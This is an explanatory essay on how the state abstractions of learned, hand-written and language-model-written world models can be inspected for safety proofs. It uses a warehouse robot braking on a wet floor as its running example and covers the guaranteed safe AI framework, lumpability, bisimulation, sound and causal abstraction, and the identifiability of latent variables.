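# Making the state abstractions of learned and AI-built world models inspectable

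## What a world model keeps and leaves out, and why a safety guarantee depends on it

A world model predicts how an environment changes after each action. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking one, and safety engineers use them to work out in advance whether a system could do harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses: a planner searches the model for a good action, a learning system practises on simulated experience, and an evaluator tests how a candidate system behaves inside the model.

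Every world model keeps some features of the world, leaves out or merges others, and fixes which things can influence which. Any safety proof that relies on the model depends on those choices. The choices are written down when people write the model by hand, but it is much less obvious how to identify them when a neural network learns the model from data or a language model writes it as a program.

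The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment. For a warehouse robot, it includes the robot's position and speed, where the people are, what the robot is carrying, and what the floor is like. An *observation* is what the sensors pick up, usually only part of the state. A laser scanner measures the distance to a person but may not detect whether the floor is wet. An *action* is something the system can do, such as braking. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. Researchers usually write it as a probability, p(next state | state, action), because the same action in the same state can have different results.

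A *state abstraction* maps detailed states of the world to the smaller set of states that a model distinguishes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a function φ: S → S_φ, where S is the set of true states and S_φ is the smaller set of abstract states. If φ maps two true states to the same abstract state, the model has to make the same prediction for both, even if their actual outcomes differ.

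### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s and must stop within 2 m when a person steps into its path. A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. On a dry floor the robot brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in 0.5 m. On a wet floor it brakes at only 0.8 m/s² and needs 2.5 m, so it would hit a person 2 m away at about 0.9 m/s.

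Now suppose the engineers recorded only runs on dry floors and fitted a model that has no variable for the floor's condition. In that model, every stop takes 0.5 m. Someone could correctly prove from the model that the robot always stops in time, with 1.5 m to spare, even though the real robot is unsafe.

The numbers are made up, but the situation is ordinary. MiR's *Test braking distance*, a page from a robot maker's manual, gives the same square law, in which doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. It also lists floor friction, slope, payload weight and payload position as factors that lengthen a stop. A fitted model could lack any of these variables. The installer has to repeat the brake test with the heaviest and lightest loads and on the steepest slope the robot will meet.

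*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) contains a real proof close to this one. It uses a theorem prover to show that a broad class of robot controllers never drives into a stationary obstacle. The safe distance starts from v²/(2b), where b is braking power, and adds terms for the distance the robot covers before its controller reacts. The paper says that verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". A later version of the model allows for slippery ground with a factor Δ, the fraction of braking power that remains in the worst case, and the leading term becomes v²/(2bΔ). For b = 4 and Δ = 0.2, that comes to 2.5 m, the wet-floor distance above. The change to the formula was small, but someone had to think of slippery ground before making it.

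Adding a few wet runs to the data would not necessarily help. When a model merges several true states, its prediction for the merged state is a weighted sum of the predictions for those states. If one run in twenty is wet, the average stopping distance is 0.6 m, a distance the robot never produces on any floor. A model that predicts the full range of outcomes and their probabilities does better. It gives a one-in-twenty chance of overrunning, but that figure holds only while one stop in twenty is on a wet floor, and that share changes a lot on a rainy day with the loading doors open. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the general condition that the weights must follow the true frequencies of the merged states as those frequencies change.

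### Variables, granularity and causal structure

Anyone who audits a world model needs to find three things. The first is the set of *variables*, the features of the world that the model represents. The fitted robot model fails on this count because it has no variable for the floor.

Another is *granularity*, how finely the model divides the values of the variables it keeps. At 2 m/s the robot needs a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² to stop within 2 m. So for this one requirement a very coarse floor variable would do, with a single division between floors that allow 1 m/s² and floors that don't. The division has to fall in the right place, though. If the model files damp concrete under "dry", and damp concrete gives 0.9 m/s², the robot overruns by about 20 cm although the model has a variable for the floor. (Theorists have formal tests for whether a grouping is fine enough for a given question.)

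The third is *causal structure*, meaning which variables can affect which others in the model. A model could track the floor but use it only to predict wheel wear, in which case it would still predict a 0.5 m stop. A subtler mistake occurs when the model leaves out a common cause. If the cleaners switch on a warning lamp whenever they mop, and mopping also lengthens the stops, a model with a variable for the lamp but none for the floor will associate long stops with the lamp. It may predict quite well from ordinary records, but it will also predict that switching the lamp off shortens the braking distance. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, warn about this kind of distortion. They also complain that "world model" is used for predictors, compressed representations and causal models alike, though only causal models support conclusions about what happens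 when someone intervenes.

A model is *inspectable*, in the sense that matters here, if a person can find out and check all three.

### What is hard to see in networks, programs and hand-written models

How hard it is to find out what a world model keeps depends on how the model is represented. A neural network summarizes the situation in a list of numbers called the *latent state*. It computes this list from the history of observations and actions, and training adjusts the computation until the network predicts well. No number in the list is labeled "floor". Information about the floor may be spread over many numbers or may be gone, and someone reading the list can't tell which. Wang and colleagues note that such states can compress hazards or merge them with harmless situations, and that the information they retain may not be directly visible.

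World models can leave out details that matter for safety, partly because training doesn't reward keeping them. Some systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, learn only what they need to predict reward and choose moves, and never reconstruct what the sensors saw. Wang and colleagues distinguish sufficiency for the task from sufficiency for safety, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, if a delivery robot is rewarded for arriving on time and has never met a person on a wet floor, training gives its model no reason to represent whether the floor is wet. Models that output video are easier to look at, but realistic video can still get the physics wrong. It might show a convincing wet floor but have the robot stop on it in half a metre, when a real robot would slide further.

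A *code world model* is a world model written as an executable program, usually by a language model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a loop in which a language model writes a program in a formal modelling language, a verifier checks it against a specification and returns counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. The variables have names, so anyone who reads code can list them, but what the program leaves out is harder to see. A line that sets deceleration to 4.0 looks like a fact of physics, and nothing in the code shows that it treats all floors as the same. The verifier won't catch the omission either, because it explores only the program, and no run of the program contains a wet floor.

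Models that people write also leave things out, but the writers can often explain why. Mitsch and colleagues list their simplifications: they treat the robot as a point, let it drive only forwards along arcs, and assume a known top speed for moving obstacles. A reader can argue with each of these, but can't see the assumptions that the modellers found too obvious to write down. Most readers, including warehouse managers, also can't follow assumptions written in a specialist notation such as differential dynamic logic, which Mitsch and colleagues use.

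### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using world models in this way is the *guaranteed safe AI* framework, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out. They argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss a failure and because the conditions of use drift away from the conditions of the test. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three parts:

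- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's variables;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Formally, the world model is a function from a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The set represents uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If the engineers don't know how often the floor is wet, the model can include both a wet floor and a dry one without weighting them, and the verifier must then establish safety for both. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions), and the verifier computes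 or estimates that value. The guarantee therefore always applies to a policy and a world model together, and the same policy can get a different value under a different model.

The framework places no demands on the AI system itself, which can be completely opaque. No one has to understand the proof either, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm it. This is attractive, and it means that nearly all the human judgement in the scheme goes into the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and say the world model should ideally be interpretable because people have to be able to trust it.

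They rank the ways to get a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the robot.

| Level | World model | What someone could check about the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions sit in the training data and in the AI's implementation | Whether the data include wet runs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its output on wet-floor cases that someone thinks to try |
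| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against specific human-made models | Whether it gives enough credence to a textbook braking model with friction in it |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | Every variable and every link |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Whether the proof covers every floor the robot can meet |
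| 5 | None. The specification must hold in all possible worlds | Nothing, since the requirement covers every floor |

A *sound abstraction*, at Level 4, is a simplified model that allows every behaviour the detailed system can show, and perhaps more. The model fitted to dry runs is not sound, because the real robot can slide 2.5 m and the model does not allow this. A model that permits any deceleration from 0.8 to 4 m/s² is sound for both floors and needs no floor variable. However, the proof now holds only up to about 1.8 m/s, so the robot has to move a little more slowly on dry days too. Level 5 is impossible for this requirement, because some possible floor has no grip.

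Dalrymple and colleagues put programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits them. They put hand-built models at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because an engineer can leave the floor out of a model as easily as a network can, and writing the equations by hand proves nothing about how they relate to physics. They expect systems to mix levels, with stronger models of sensors than of people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still hard to build. Dalrymple was at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has funded a programme on the idea.

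Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will work. A coarser model can make the specification easier to state and the proof easier to find, though it is less accurate. For a self-driving car, they would include weather and time of day. Similarly, a model used to check that the robot "stops within 2 m" must distinguish wet floors from dry ones but can ignore the colour of the paint. That distinction can't be derived from the specification alone, which doesn't mention water. Someone has to know that floors get wet and that wet floors increase stopping distance.

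### Is the world too complex to model?

An obvious objection is that no one can model the world accurately enough for this to work. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies, some stronger than others.

They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but long runs require a very small ε. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, and with ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to 37%. Keeping it at 99% over those 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Engineers also have to estimate ε, and if they had logged only dry runs, they would have seen no errors at all.

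They also argue that the existence of an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may well be right, but it would show only that such a model can exist inside a machine, not that people could read it.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems the best of the three replies, as long as the model is inspectable, because a black-box simulator makes none of its assumptions explicit.

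*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, picks out two critiques as the most substantive. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people spent the time listing the threats they worry about. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. A commenter answered that the Standard Model of particle physics does supply complete laws for everyday matter. Even if that is true, the laws don't contain the facts of a particular place, such as whether there is a puddle in aisle seven. Dalrymple and colleagues concede as much with the example of toxicity, which depends on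 what human cells happen to be like as well as on physics.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves from checking whether an AI is safe to checking whether a model matches the world. The change is worthwhile only if the second check is easier, which depends on whether people can see what the model contains.

Checks during operation can catch some of what the model misses, and Dalrymple and colleagues want them, along with a backup system that can take over. Mitsch and colleagues describe monitors that compare each new sensor reading with what the verified model allows, and stop the robot when the two disagree. On the wet floor, such a monitor would detect that the speed was falling too slowly, but only after the robot had started braking, so its response of applying the brakes would not help. It would help only if an earlier, routine stop had exposed the mismatch while nobody was in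 the way. A warning could come sooner in an example from Delgrange, where a warehouse delivery agent trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it is used by forklifts that never appeared in training. A verifier that tracked how much data supported each prediction could mark the route as uncertified before the agent took it.

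### What an audit would hand over

The person who relies on the proof, such as the warehouse's safety officer, needs a list of the model's variables with the real quantity each one stands for, the range of real conditions the model treats as the same, and the causal links the conclusion depends on. She also needs to know which conditions the data covered. She does not need the network's weights or the text of the proof. The list cannot come from the model alone, because a missing variable leaves no trace in it. The auditors have to get candidate variables from other sources, such as the friction, slope and payload listed in the manual, and test whether changing each one changes the model's predictions.

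For the robot, the finding would be that the proof assumes the brakes slow it at 4 m/s² on every floor, but that figure comes only from runs on dry floors. Knowing this, she could keep the robot out of wet aisles, cap its speed at 1.7 m/s, or send the model back to have a floor variable added and a new proof done.

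## Theory: when a set of states is detailed enough for a question

A world model can leave out any detail that doesn't change the answers people want from it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have several exact tests for when states can be merged without changing those answers, and some are much stricter than others. A model can pass a test that guarantees good decisions and still fail the one that a safety proof relies on.

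### Lumpability

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in now. Suppose someone sorts the states into groups and records only the group at each step. The chain is *lumpable* for that grouping if the sequence of groups is also a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever the system starts. Kemeny and Snell found the exact condition, which Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, quote. For every pair of groups E and F,

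Σ_{k∈F} p(k | i) has the same value for every state i in E,

where p(k | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state k. Two states can share a group only if they have the same chance of moving into each group.

The robot model without a floor variable fails this test by the largest possible margin. Its merged state is "moving at 2 m/s with a person 2 m ahead", from which the robot stops in time with probability 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one. One logged run in twenty was on a wet floor, so the fitted model gives 0.95, a weighted average of the two. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, allow any weights that add up to 1 within a group, so the same grouping could produce many models, and the weights in this one come only from the log. The merging also creates the model's randomness, since each stop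 has a definite outcome once the floor is known. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, notes more generally that merging states loses information even when the underlying dynamics are deterministic.

After merging, the past also helps predict what happens next, even when the current merged state is known. If a floor stays wet for a whole shift, a robot that has just slid will slide again. The merged model treats the stops as independent, so it gives two slides in a row a probability of 0.05², or 1 in 400, when the true probability is 1 in 20.

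The obvious fix is to split the group into wet and dry. In *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh study the general case of predicting only certain features. They note that accurate predictions generally need finer distinctions than the features themselves provide, and look for the smallest sufficient refinement.

The states may need further splitting. Once the model has a floor variable, lumpability requires every state grouped as "dry" to have the same chance of being wet at the next step. An aisle that the cleaners are about to mop has a higher chance than the others, so the model must include the cleaning rota, and then whatever changes the rota. Exact lumpability can therefore require the model to include a good deal of the world.

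### Weaker tests for models with actions

A *Markov decision process* adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. *Bisimulation* extends lumpability to it. Two states s₁ and s₂ can share a group only if, for every action a, they give the same reward, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and for every group G,

Σ_{s′∈G} p(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′∈G} p(s′ | s₂, a).

A *homomorphism* can rename actions as well as merge states. It consists of a map f on states and, for each state s, a map g_s on actions. Taking action g_s(a) from f(s) in the small model must give the same reward, and the same probability of reaching each merged state, as taking a from s. Two mirror-image aisles can then share a state, with "turn left" in one matched to "turn right" in the other. Bisimulation is the special case in which every action keeps its name.

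Planners often need less detail. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted previously proposed abstractions into five kinds, and restated them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* expresses each kind as a yes-or-no test on pairs of states. In the table, Q^π(s, a) is the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and Q* is the same quantity for the best policy.

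| Kind | States can share a group only if | What survives the merging |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | they pass the bisimulation test | Predictions of the reward and the next group |
| φ_Qπ | Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every action and every policy that treats merged states alike | The value of each such policy |
| φ_Q* | Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action | The value of each action, given the best play afterwards |
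| φ_a* | one action is best throughout the group and has the same value throughout | The best action and its value |
| φ_π* | one action is best throughout the group | The best action only |

With any of the first four kinds of abstraction, the best policy in the small model is also best in the full one, but with φ_π* it may not be. Walsh and colleagues show this in a grid world whose states have two coordinates, plus a colour and a counter. The φ_Q* version kept the colour and both coordinates, and φ_a* kept both coordinates. φ_π* kept only one coordinate, which was too little for a planner to find the best route.

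When a person steps out, the robot's best action is to brake hard, whether the floor is wet or dry. So φ_π* can merge the wet and dry states, and the merged model still identifies the right action, but it can't predict whether the robot will stop in time. A model good enough to drive the robot may therefore be useless for proving that the robot is safe. The stricter kinds of abstraction keep the wet and dry states separate, but only if the reward penalizes collisions.

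The weaker tests are popular because they save so much memory. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) uses a φ_Q* abstraction for robot manipulation, and a comparison run without any abstraction was impossible because the system quickly ran out of memory. Exact tests can also be too strict to be useful. Under bisimulation, a floor that allows an acceleration of 0.80 m/s² and one that allows 0.81 m/s² are different states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction cannot merge any states when no two situations are exactly alike. They instead merge states that are similar and bound the resulting loss, but again only the loss of reward.

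### Finer and coarser abstractions

An abstraction φ₁ is *finer* than φ₂, and φ₂ is *coarser* than φ₁, if φ₂ merges every pair of states that φ₁ merges:

φ₁(s) = φ₁(s′) implies φ₂(s) = φ₂(s′), for all states s and s′.

Abstractions range from the finest, which merges no states, to the coarsest, which merges them all. The conditions in the table get weaker from top to bottom, so the coarsest abstraction that meets each condition is at least as coarse as the one for the row above.

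Many pairs of abstractions can't be ranked in this order. Suppose one robot model tracks the floor but not the payload, and another tracks the payload but not the floor. The floor model merges light and heavy loads on a dry floor, and the payload model merges wet and dry floors under a light load. Each merges states that the other keeps apart, so neither is finer. Counting states doesn't rank them either, because each model could have two. A model that tracks both floor and payload is finer than either.

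Vereecken and colleagues prove that a finer abstraction permits every policy that a coarser one permits, so refining a model never lowers the best result achievable with it. This guarantee does not apply to the floor model and the payload model. The floor model is better at predicting slides, while the payload model may be better at predicting whether the robot tips over on a bend. People have to choose between them based on the question they are asking or a statistical comparison of the models' predictions.

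### Sound abstraction

A safety proof doesn't need the exact probability of a wet floor if the model allows for one at every moment. *Sound abstraction* makes this precise, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the condition as

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

with ∘ read from left to right. Here f: X → ΔX is the real dynamics, which takes each real state to a probability distribution over real states. The relation a: X → P(A) links each real state to a set of abstract states, and g: A → ΔA is the model's dynamics. The left side lets the world take a step and then simplifies the result. The right side simplifies first and then lets the model take a step. The sign ⪯ means that the right side allows everything the left side can produce.

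The model that permits any deceleration from 0.8 to 4 m/s² meets this condition. In the formula, a allows this range because it can link one real state to many abstract ones, here one for each deceleration. Using this model no longer requires the cleaning rota, but a verifier can prove only that the robot stops from 2 m/s within 2.5 m, not within the required 2 m. Soundness guarantees that the robot is safe if the model is safe, but a danger in the model may not exist in reality.

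Dalrymple and colleagues would use the same device for people. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and suggest listing each person's possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. This keeps the model short, but the list needs limits. If people in the model can appear right in front of the robot at any moment, the robot can be safe only by staying parked.

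Probabilities can have bounds as well. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, compare three ways to fill in the transitions of a merged state:

- An *average* gives each merged state equal weight. If an action reaches some third state with probability 0.1 from one merged state and 0 from the other, the merged probability is 0.05.
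- An *interval* keeps both extremes, here 0 to 0.1.
- A *game* gives an imaginary opponent the choice of which real state the system is in, and the policy then picks its action.

They prove that the interval and game versions always bracket the true value, while averages guarantee neither a lower nor an upper bound. In their counterexample, the best achievable chance of reaching a goal is 0.6, but averaging over two merged states gives 0.5 and averaging over three gives 1. For the robot, the interval is 0 to 1, which is correct but almost uninformative. Still, a reader can see from the wide interval that the merged states behave very differently, which isn't apparent from the single figure of 0.95.

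### Refinement from counterexamples

When a sound model is too loose to prove a property, *counterexample-guided refinement* is a way to search for the detail to restore. Suppose a second robot has a moisture sensor and keeps to 1.7 m/s on wet floors. It stops within 2 m everywhere, but we can't prove this using the model without a floor variable. The procedure is as follows.

1. The verifier searches the coarse model for a run that breaks the requirement. It finds one in which the robot travels at 2 m/s, decelerates at 0.8 m/s² and slides 2.5 m.
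2. The verifier replays the run in a more detailed model. The replay fails, because this robot reaches 2 m/s only on dry floors and decelerates at 0.8 m/s² only on wet ones.
3. The procedure finds the merged state where the replay broke down, and looks for a variable that separates the real states that can reach that point from those that could carry on as the run requires. Here that variable is the floor.
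4. It splits the merged state by that variable and the search starts again. The robot now stops in 0.5 m on dry floors and about 1.8 m on wet ones, and the proof succeeds.

For the original robot, which has no sensor, the replay in step 2 succeeds. The counterexample therefore shows a real hazard and its cause, the wet floor.

This is probably the most useful idea in the theory for someone inspecting a model, because it adds a variable only when a particular proof needs it, and the failed run shows why the variable is needed. However, the procedure takes its new variables from the detailed model. If engineers also fitted that model to runs on dry floors, replaying a run in it will not reveal that the floor matters. They could instead replay the suspicious run on the real robot, which is slower but can reveal a variable that nobody had modelled.

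### Causal abstraction

Unlike the tests so far, *causal abstraction* covers what happens when someone directly changes a variable, as when a worker switches the warning lamp on by hand. It compares two *structural causal models*, in which a formula computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one of these formulas with a fixed value. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

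Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first formal version, the *exact transformation*, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It needs a map τ from detailed values to simple ones and a map ω from detailed interventions to simple ones. For every intervention ι on an agreed list,

τ(P_L after ι) = P_H after ω(ι),

where P_L and P_H are the probability distributions of the detailed and simple models, and τ applied to a distribution means translating every outcome in it.

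In a simple model with only two variables, the cleaners' warning lamp increases the robot's stopping distance. If a worker switches on the lamp over a dry floor, the model predicts a stop in 2.5 m, but the real robot stops in 0.5 m. The two routes give different results, so the simple model is not a causal abstraction.

But that verdict depends on the list of interventions. Suppose the list contains only "mop" and "don't mop", and ω translates them into "lamp on" and "lamp off". If the lamp comes on whenever someone mops and only then, and nothing but mopping wets the floor, the lamp model passes perfectly.

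Beckers and Halpern thought the definition too permissive. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), they construct two completely unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other only because of the chosen noise probabilities. Their *uniform* version requires that a match be possible for every noise distribution of the detailed model. A *τ-abstraction* also derives ω from τ, so a modeller can't choose which interventions to pair. Mopping fixes neither the lamp variable nor the stopping distance directly, so it would correspond to making no intervention on the simple model, and the lamp model fails. A *strong* τ-abstraction must also cover every intervention that the simple model allows, so a modeller can't omit the lamp switch from the list.

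Even so, τ needs to be checked. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows that a transformation can remain exact after values with equal probability are reshuffled, even if the new map makes no causal sense. A theorem also shows that the criterion is trivial if τ can be arbitrarily complicated.

*Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) compares these definitions with others from category theory. One of the latter, by Rischel, uses separate maps for the variables and for their values. This separation would suit an audit, because auditors have to check separately which variables a model keeps and how finely it divides their values.

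### Abstraction error and lossy models

Few simple models match a detailed one exactly, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, relaxes the definition to allow an *abstraction error*, the distance between the results of the two routes. For the lamp model, the error is 2 m of stopping distance when a worker uses the switch and zero when the cleaners mop. If nine interventions in ten are mopping, the average error is 0.2 m, but the worst case is still 2 m. Researchers use both summaries, but the worst case is the one to report for a safety claim.

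The error also depends on background conditions. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, note that earlier learning methods assume one fixed distribution of noise, while a uniform abstraction has to hold for all of them and so can't be learned from finite data. They instead look for the τ with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions within a chosen radius of the observed one. In their tests, this method beat existing ones when conditions shifted, or when the causal structure or the map between interventions was partly wrong. The theory assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes, and the method is limited to linear maps. If the log contains only runs on a dry floor, a small radius may also fail to cover the conditions on a wet one.

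*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from the *abstract invariance condition*, which older definitions of causal abstraction require. Under this condition, two values can be merged only if they have the same downstream effects. The condition is a causal relative of lumpability, and ordinary simplifications often break it. In the paper's example, customers can buy either of two cheap insurance plans, one that pays 90% of claims and one that pays 10%, so "the effect of buying a cheap plan" has no single value.

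Their solution, the *projected abstraction*, treats a cheap plan as a random draw from the good and bad cheap plans, and moves the lost detail into the model's noise. The odds of the draw can depend on other variables, such as the insurer. One insurer sells the good plan four times as often as the bad one, so its customers on cheap plans have a 74% chance of success with a claim. At a second insurer the proportions are reversed and the chance is 26%. This is a consistent way to calculate with a lossy model and is useful for estimating averages, but the robot's 0.95 would still change whenever the mix of floors did.

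### Building an abstraction around one property

Schmidt and colleagues start from the property that someone wants to check and use it to choose which states to merge. Their running example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The full model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. Having a passenger on board doesn't affect the risk of a flat battery, so a model for checking that risk can ignore whether the taxi is carrying one.

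The method first computes, for every state, the best achievable probability of satisfying or violating the property, and marks the states above or below a threshold. Next it looks for *causes*, which are minimal sets of conditions on the variables that guarantee that a state is marked. One cause in the taxi example is that the battery is at least 1 and both coordinates are at least 2, which places the taxi at the charging station. The method then merges states that satisfy the same causes. A person can read the causes to see which variables the model distinguishes and where along each variable's scale it separates states.

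The usual approach, dropping whole variables that are irrelevant, left the model unchanged in 38% of the benchmarks because every variable mattered somewhere. Merging states by causes in a single pass kept less than a fifth of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A slower version that repeats the analysis in finer slices gave the best guarantees, with tight bounds on 10 of the 14, but good policies on only 5. Averaged models often performed well but were sometimes badly wrong, as the theorem allows. Reusing causes computed on small models also shrank larger versions of the same models, though the resulting policy was sometimes the worst possible.

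The method has to solve the full model before it can simplify it, and some of the searches for causes timed out after 12 hours. For now, it can therefore explain only models that people can already analyse. It also needs meaningful variables. On artificial benchmarks whose variables had little structure, the abstraction could collapse to two states. A network's latent state would be a poor starting point because its numbers have no labels.

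### Naming the questions

Each of these tests shows only whether a model is detailed enough for a particular set of questions. As Rubenstein and colleagues write in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, "There is no such thing as a 'correct' model". For example, the robot model without a floor variable is good enough to choose when to brake. With a range of decelerations, it is also good enough to prove a 2.5 m limit, but not a 2 m limit.

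Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model with enough granularity to *express* the safety specification. This is necessary but, as lumpability shows, not sufficient. Expressing "stops within 2 m" requires only a distance, but predicting whether the robot will do so also requires information about the floor. Auditors would do better to list the outcomes to predict, the actions and interventions to cover, and the range of conditions. They can then check whether any two situations that the model merges would give different answers. For the robot, the entry might read: stopping distance at up to 2 m/s, under braking, mopping and use of the lamp switch, on level floors that allow deceleration of 0.8 to 4 m/s². If the warehouse later builds a ramp, someone has to repeat the check.

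## Theory: whether a model's own variables can be recovered at all

The tests in the previous section start from a model with named variables, but the numbers in a network's latent state have no names, so someone first has to work out what they stand for. Sometimes this is impossible however much data there is, because several sets of variables fit the data equally well.

Suppose a robot's position x and velocity v are independent standard Gaussians. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither carries any information about the other. Now define

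u = (x + v)/√2 and w = (x − v)/√2.

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and applying the same formulas to u and w gives back x and v. A network could store u and w instead without losing information, and no test of their distribution would reveal the swap. But neither number is a physical quantity. The rule "keep the velocity below 1" becomes u − w < √2, and changing u alone changes both the position and the velocity.

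u and w are a rotated copy of x and v (counting mirror images as rotations). A model's variables are *identifiable* if the data and the training objective determine them, up to harmless changes such as renaming. A rotation is fairly harmless to an auditor who has measured some velocities, because she can fit a probe that finds the right combination of u and w. It is a bigger problem for a variable that nobody has measured, such as the state of the floor, because she has nothing to fit a probe to. Looking at the model's variables one at a time won't help either if each is a mixture.

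### Recovery up to a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a training method for networks that compare observations by their latent states instead of their pixels. The method pulls the latent states of consecutive observations together. It also makes the latent states follow a standard Gaussian across the whole dataset, which stops the network from mapping everything to one point. The theory assumes that the world's true variables z are independent standard Gaussians that drift according to

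z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. An unknown process, which can be very nonlinear, turns z into observations. Klindt and colleagues prove that the network does best exactly when its latent state is Qz, where Q is a rotation. It therefore recovers the true variables, but possibly mixed together like u and w.

The proof works because nonlinear distortions are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a true variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, while the correlation is 0.9² = 0.81 for a purely quadratic function of it and 0.73 for a cubic one. The objective rewards high correlation, so any distortion lowers the score. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout explained over 99.9% of the variance with up to 2,048 true variables.

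The assumptions exclude many cases an auditor would worry about. The observations have to determine the state, so no network could recover a wet floor from a laser scanner that can't detect one. The latent state also needs at least as many numbers as there are true variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave a network too few numbers for eight true variables, it kept as many variables as it had room for and recovered the rest poorly. They leave open which variables a network keeps. A model could therefore represent seven variables accurately and the eighth hardly at all. An auditor can detect this without knowing the true variables by enlarging the latent state until the extra numbers stop adding independent variation. In Klindt and colleagues' tests, that happened once the network had more than eight numbers.

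A second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the method guarantees linear recovery only if the variables are Gaussian. A variable with only two values, such as whether a floor is wet or dry, is not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear readout explained up to 95% of the variance. When they instead used consecutive frames from recordings of the arm carrying out a learned policy, the readout explained 71% of the variance for one joint and essentially none for the other. With frames eight steps apart, it explained about 80% for each. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one reduced recovery, but a working robot produces recordings like these.

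The method often fails only partially. In *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) calculated its best possible performance on seven simulated physical systems with non-Gaussian variables. A linear readout would explain about 90% of the variance on the smooth systems and 99% on the two chaotic ones. Their company, ARYA Labs, proposes a symbolic alternative that recovers the variables exactly, but only because it requires a library that already contains the system's governing equations.

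### Separating the individual variables

To undo the rotation, an auditor needs information from outside the distribution of the latent state. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses information about which sensor readings each variable affects. Suppose a laser measures the robot's position, x, and a wheel sensor measures its velocity, v. Each variable then affects one reading, for a total of two dependencies. The mixtures u and w each affect both readings, for a total of four. DSReg searches the possible rotations for the one with the fewest dependencies.

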